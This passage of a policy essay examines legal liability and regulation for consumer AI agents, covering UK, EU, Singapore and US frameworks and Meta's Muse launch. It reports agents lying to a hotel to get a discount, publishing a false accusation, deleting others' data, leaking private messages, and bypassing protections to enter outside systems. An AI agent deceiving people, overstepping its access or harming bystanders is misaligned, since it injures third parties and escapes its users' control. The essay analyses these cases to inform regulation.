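- The product breaks mandatory safety requirements.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage.

Suppose a woman asks her agent to tidy a folder she shares with her brother, and it permanently deletes his only copies of his holiday photographs. He has no contract with the provider and can't inspect its model. If the provider refuses to hand over the agent's records, the court can presume a defect. The directive also counts the destruction of private data as damage, so he could claim compensation even though nothing physical was damaged.

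The directive would help Shambaugh much less. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed data. It doesn't compensate for lost reputation, a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss on its own. It also excludes free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, such as many of the programs hobbyists use to run agents at home. Most of the harms in the Lisbon example therefore fall outside the directive, including the discount the hotel gave because of a lie and the leak of the friend's passport number.

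UK law covers even less. Pinsent Masons notes that the current regime under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to physical products. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has provisionally proposed a definition of "product" that includes software and AI systems. Its consultation, *Product liability*, runs until 14 January 2027.

A wider definition would not be enough. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) notes that courts currently judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied. A kettle changes little after that, but a provider can replace an agent's model overnight. The fault that deletes the brother's photographs might arrive in an update two years after his sister signed up. The commission is also considering whether "damage" should include destroyed or corrupted data, as it now does in the EU.

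| Harm to someone else | Claim against the user | Claim against the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The agent publishes a false accusation | Defamation, if the user was at fault | Difficult, since the provider may never have seen the post |
| It deletes a relative's photographs | Negligence, if the user was careless | Product liability in the EU, for newer commercial products |
| It reveals a friend's private message | Usually weak under data protection law | Data protection law in the UK and EU |
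| It lies to a hotel to get $40 off | Misrepresentation, more easily if the user knew | Difficult, because the hotel has only lost money |

### People whose messages an agent reads

Agents are more likely to expose other people's information than to publish attacks on them. Expansión's *Muse, la IA de Meta, quiere hacer tus compras* (2026) reports that Muse sent a Meta employee a reminder containing a Signal message from her sister, although the employee said she hadn't given the agent access to other apps. The same Reuters investigation found that Muse had shown users conversations meant for other people.

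Even an agent that works properly reads what other people wrote. Most of a user's inbox comes from others, and it may include a friend's diagnosis or a colleague's complaint about the boss. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) gives the milder example of an agent that looks through someone's contacts to send invitations. Malcolm is an executive director at the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

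Data protection law in the UK and the EU doesn't apply to people who handle information for purely personal purposes. A user who lets an agent read a sister's email therefore usually owes her nothing under that law. The exemption sensibly keeps regulators out of private matters such as family address books, but it doesn't cover the provider. If the provider breaks the rules and the sister suffers as a result, she can claim compensation from it for distress as well as for lost money.

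Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) says that before giving an agent access to an inbox, companies should decide which data it needs, find a lawful basis for processing that data, work out how to inform the people affected and consider a formal risk assessment.

Informing people is the hardest of these. An inbox may contain messages from 2,000 people, and it would be strange for Meta to notify all of them because one user installed Muse. The law allows companies to skip individual notices when sending them would take disproportionate effort, but they must then protect people in other ways. The best protection is for the agent to read less. For example, an agent looking for a hotel confirmation can search for messages from the hotel without opening those from the user's sister.

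A proactive agent is harder to limit. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Muse can review a connected email account and point out anything important, but it doesn't download the whole inbox unless the user asks. To find the important messages, the software has to process some unimportant ones. Users can also tell Muse to forget a person, but that person has no such control and would first have to learn that Muse has stored information about them.

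### The UK launch of Muse

Most of the claims described so far come too late to prevent harm, and many injured people will never bring one. The sister may not know that an agent read her message. A hotel won't sue over $40. A hobbyist who defames someone may have no money to pay damages. Regulation can impose duties on companies before anyone is hurt. The UK launch of Muse shows how this works when a product arrives before the detailed rules.

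On 16 November 2026 the four UK regulators in the DRCF wrote to ministers about personal AI agents. According to Legal 500's summary, they expect firms to talk to them early, meet the legal requirements before launch, and check that they still meet them whenever the product changes. Muse became available in the UK eight days after the letter.

Legal checks need repeating because agents change quickly. OpenAI's cloud browser could at first use only public pages, but within a few months it could also sign in to sites and make payments. An update that gives an agent a new source of data, allows a new kind of action or removes an approval step can change which laws apply, even if the product keeps its name and purpose.

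The CMA, which enforces consumer law, had been talking to Meta for a few weeks before the launch. LBC reports that its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer, and that the regulator now had to examine "how Muse actually works in practice".

Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the UK terms now require Meta to use "reasonable skill and care". According to a Politico comparison relayed in El Balad's *بوليتيكو*, the UK terms set no cap on Meta's liability, while the US terms generally cap it at $250, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. The US terms also exclude liability for the agent's mistaken or unauthorised actions as far as the law allows.

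This helps users, though perhaps less than it seems. UK law already requires reasonable skill and care in consumer contracts, so the new wording mainly stops the terms from suggesting otherwise. No court has decided what the standard means for an agent. Meta could argue that a careful company can still supply software that sometimes gets things wrong, and it warns users in its terms that this may happen. The change also does not protect the user's sister, who has no contract with Meta.

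The ICO's arrangement could help her more. When Muse launched, the ICO announced that Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, so that the regulator could scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. If Meta reports that Muse has shown conversations to the wrong people, the ICO can act without waiting for a complaint. But the ICO's statement doesn't specify what Meta has to report or how often. Because the scheme is voluntary, it is also least reliable when Meta has bad news to report, although the ICO keeps its ordinary legal powers if Meta holds something back.

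Meta declined the FCA's suggestion that they test Muse together in the regulator's sandbox, a controlled setting where firms try out products under supervision. Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* reports that the FCA wanted to study how the agent treated ordinary consumers, including those who might not understand the consequences of their instructions. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said that such tests normally take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA about its plans only in October. Meta responded that it had "engaged constructively" with regulators.

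It is hard to blame Meta for declining a test that the law didn't require. But the episode shows the limits of optional early engagement. Meta changed a document and promised to send reports, while the proposed test of the software with ordinary people never happened.

### What UK regulators already expect

No UK statute specifically covers personal agents, so regulators rely on general laws. In March 2026, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* told businesses that they answer for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does". This applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Businesses should train and test their agents, check their work regularly and fix problems quickly. A breach can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and an order to compensate customers.

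The guidance mainly concerns agents that businesses use to deal with customers, such as one that handles refund requests. Media Drum World notes that the guidance does not directly settle what happens when a shopper's own assistant misreads an instruction. One of the CMA's examples comes close to a shopper's assistant, though. In it, a comparison service's agent asks customers what they want, then finds and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The company must disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers.

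That describes much of what the Lisbon agent does. If the same duties apply to its provider, the provider should tell the user that the agent looked at only three hotels, or that one of them pays a commission. The CMA also expects the results to match what the customer asked for. A provider could argue that a general-purpose agent is different from a comparison service, but it would be odd for a company to owe its customers less because its software also does other tasks, such as answering their email.

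The FCA takes a similar view of finance. On the day of the launch, it warned that calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it from financial regulation, according to CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says*. Whether permission is needed depends on what the agent does. An agent that sorts a user's spending into categories may need no permission. If it starts to recommend credit cards and fill in the applications, its provider may be acting as a credit broker and need authorisation.

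Ashurst points out that an agent that gathers information from several websites could also fall under the UK's Online Safety Act as a search engine. An agent that compares hotels on five booking sites might qualify. If so, its provider would have to assess and reduce the risk of users coming across illegal content, such as fraudulent listings.

Data protection is the least settled area. The ICO opened a call for evidence on agents in October 2026. It had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent testing and deployment, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and entered outside systems. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", which is close to California's position in AB 316. Malcolm acknowledges that some questions are new, such as how to secure data when an agent's permissions keep changing.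 The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, so Muse will have operated in the UK for several months before providers know in detail what the regulator expects.

The CMA's record suggests how enforcement might look. Since the CMA gained the power to fine companies directly in April 2025, it has opened 20 consumer protection investigations and imposed about £12 million in fines, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA Announces Three More Consumer Protection Settlements* (2026). None of the settlements described there concerns an AI agent, though the CMA has named AI products as a new priority. Several settlements involved practices that could mislead software as easily as people. Appliances Direct, for example, automatically added paid extras to customers' orders and has to refund about £432,000.

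### The gap in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI specifically, does not fully fill these gaps. It assigns duties mainly to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them under their own authority. Article 3 excludes from the definition of a deployer anyone who uses AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The definition therefore covers an employer that uses software to screen job applicants, but not a person who uses an agent to book a holiday.

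Leaving out private users is reasonable on its own, since the law could hardly expect every holidaymaker to monitor an AI system and keep its logs. The difficulty is that Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it warns about automation bias. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, but not those used to book a hotel or answer a friend's email.

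So in the Lisbon case the user has no duties as a deployer, and the provider has no duty under Article 14 to give the user an approval step, a stop button or a readable log. If the hotel had used a high-risk system, the Act would have required human oversight. The same agent could also fall under different rules depending on what its user does with it. An employer might use it for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, and minutes later ask it to find a restaurant.

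Article 50 of the Act does give third parties one protection. It requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A hotel manager who receives a message from an agent should therefore be able to tell that software wrote it. The story about a funeral would still have been false, but the manager might have checked it before acting on it.

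Besides the Act, the Product Liability Directive, data protection law and consumer law also apply to consumer agents in Europe. None of them clearly requires an agent to ask before it posts about a stranger, and they almost entirely leave out harm to reputation. Adding consumer agents to the high-risk list would go too far, since it would impose the same paperwork on an agent that reads a calendar as on one that spends money. A narrower rule could require an effective way to stop any agent that acts outside the user's own accounts, plus approval before acts that are hard to reverse.

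### Singapore's guidance and an American draft

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to set limits on an agent's actions before deploying it, keep humans meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help end users act responsibly. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions.

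Singapore's framework addresses the problem more directly than the EU Act does, because its advice depends on what an agent can do and how much harm it could cause. An agent that only reads public websites needs fewer controls than one with a bank card. But the framework is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents, so it gives a third party harmed by an agent no new legal claim. It resembles the DRCF's expectations in the UK, except that it puts the advice in one place.

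A draft US law, the *AI AGENT Act*, would go further. Under the bill, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), an agent with access to a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner" to protect its user. The bill would also open digital markets so that start-ups offering agents could compete with the largest technology companies, and the summary mentions protecting the services that agents use from privacy and security risks. However, a duty to the user doesn't help everyone else and may even conflict with their interests, since an agent that was only loyal to its user might lie to a hotel about a funeral.

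| Framework | Binding? | What it does for consumer agents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulators | General laws bind; early engagement is mostly voluntary | Applies consumer, data and financial law to what the agent does | Detailed data guidance not due until spring 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Requires disclosure that people are dealing with AI | Human oversight only for high-risk systems |
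| Singapore | No | Advises limits and approval in proportion to risk | No new claim for injured people |
| AI AGENT Act | Not yet law | Would add a fiduciary-like duty and help start-ups compete | Focuses on users more than third parties |

### Do these duties burden useful tools?

Providers can fairly object that safety rules have downsides too. If a legal review delays a good agent by six months, a person who would have used it to cancel unwanted subscriptions keeps paying for them. Regulators rarely hear from these people, because few people complain about a product that isn't available yet.

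Small firms have a stronger version of this complaint, since much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose it costs £200,000 to assess an agent's risks and document the result. Muse has had more than 10 million downloads, according to CNA, so Meta would pay about 2p per download. A start-up with 5,000 users would pay £40 per user. Rules meant to restrain the largest companies could therefore leave them with fewer competitors. In DRCF workshops on agents, firms said that UK privacy requirements take a lot of time to navigate, and that start-ups and sole traders in particular needed clear guidance.

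Waiting until spring 2027 for that guidance is a heavier burden for a start-up than for Meta, which can afford lawyers to estimate what the ICO will want. Clearer duties could cost small firms less than vague ones. For example, the regulators could publish a standard risk assessment for common tasks, so that a two-person company didn't have to write its own.

Regulatory sandboxes also help. In November 2026 an AI agent bought nine pizzas from Papa John's in an FCA-supervised test with Lloyds Bank and the payments firm TrueLayer. Media Drum World reports that the agent had spending limits per transaction and per month, and never received the account's security details. The small order was an inexpensive way to test whether the limits held. The FCA also offers help through its AI Lab, where applications have risen by about half in a year, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services*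 (2026).

Exempting small firms entirely would be a mistake, because the harm an agent can do to a stranger depends little on its provider's size. The agent that attacked Shambaugh apparently belonged to one anonymous person. A start-up's agent with access to an inbox can leak a friend's diagnosis as completely as Meta's can. It makes more sense to scale duties to what the agent can do. An agent that can only read a calendar and suggest free evenings might need little more than secure storage. Any provider whose agent can publish under the user's name should have to test it for defamation and include an approval step.

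Regulators can adjust fines to a company's size more easily than they can adjust duties. In the settlements that Slaughter and May describe, the CMA fined Wayfair £4.8 million and Gold's Gym £45,000. The companies differed in their offences as well as their size, so this is weak evidence of a policy of scaling fines, but it shows that enforcement need not ruin a smaller company.

Wiggin notes that the DRCF thinks expecting consumers to manage AI risks themselves is unlikely to be enough, given how complex, opaque and fast the technology is. That argument is stronger for third parties, who, unlike users, can't choose an agent's settings. The ICO and the CMA do recommend some precautions for users, such as starting with the most limited mode and thinking carefully before giving an agent information about other people.

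Near-miss reporting might do more to protect the public without burdening providers much. Airlines report incidents in which nobody was hurt so that others can learn from them. Legal 500 reports that the FCA has confirmed its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If a similar rule applied to consumer agents generally, a provider would have to tell a regulator when its agent drafted a false accusation, even if a filter caught it and the person accused never knew. Other providers could then test for the same fault. The rule would have to cover only serious failures, both to keep the burden small and because reports of every wrong restaurant booking would bury the important ones.

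Duties on providers will not reach every agent. Someone who downloads open-source software, connects it to a model and gives it a blog takes on much of the provider's role as well as the user's. They choose the permissions, decide whether to have an approval step and may be the only person who could have tested the agent. It is fair to ask more of them than of a Muse user who keeps the default settings. It is also fair to ask them to put their name, or at least a working contact address, where a person their agent has attacked can find it.
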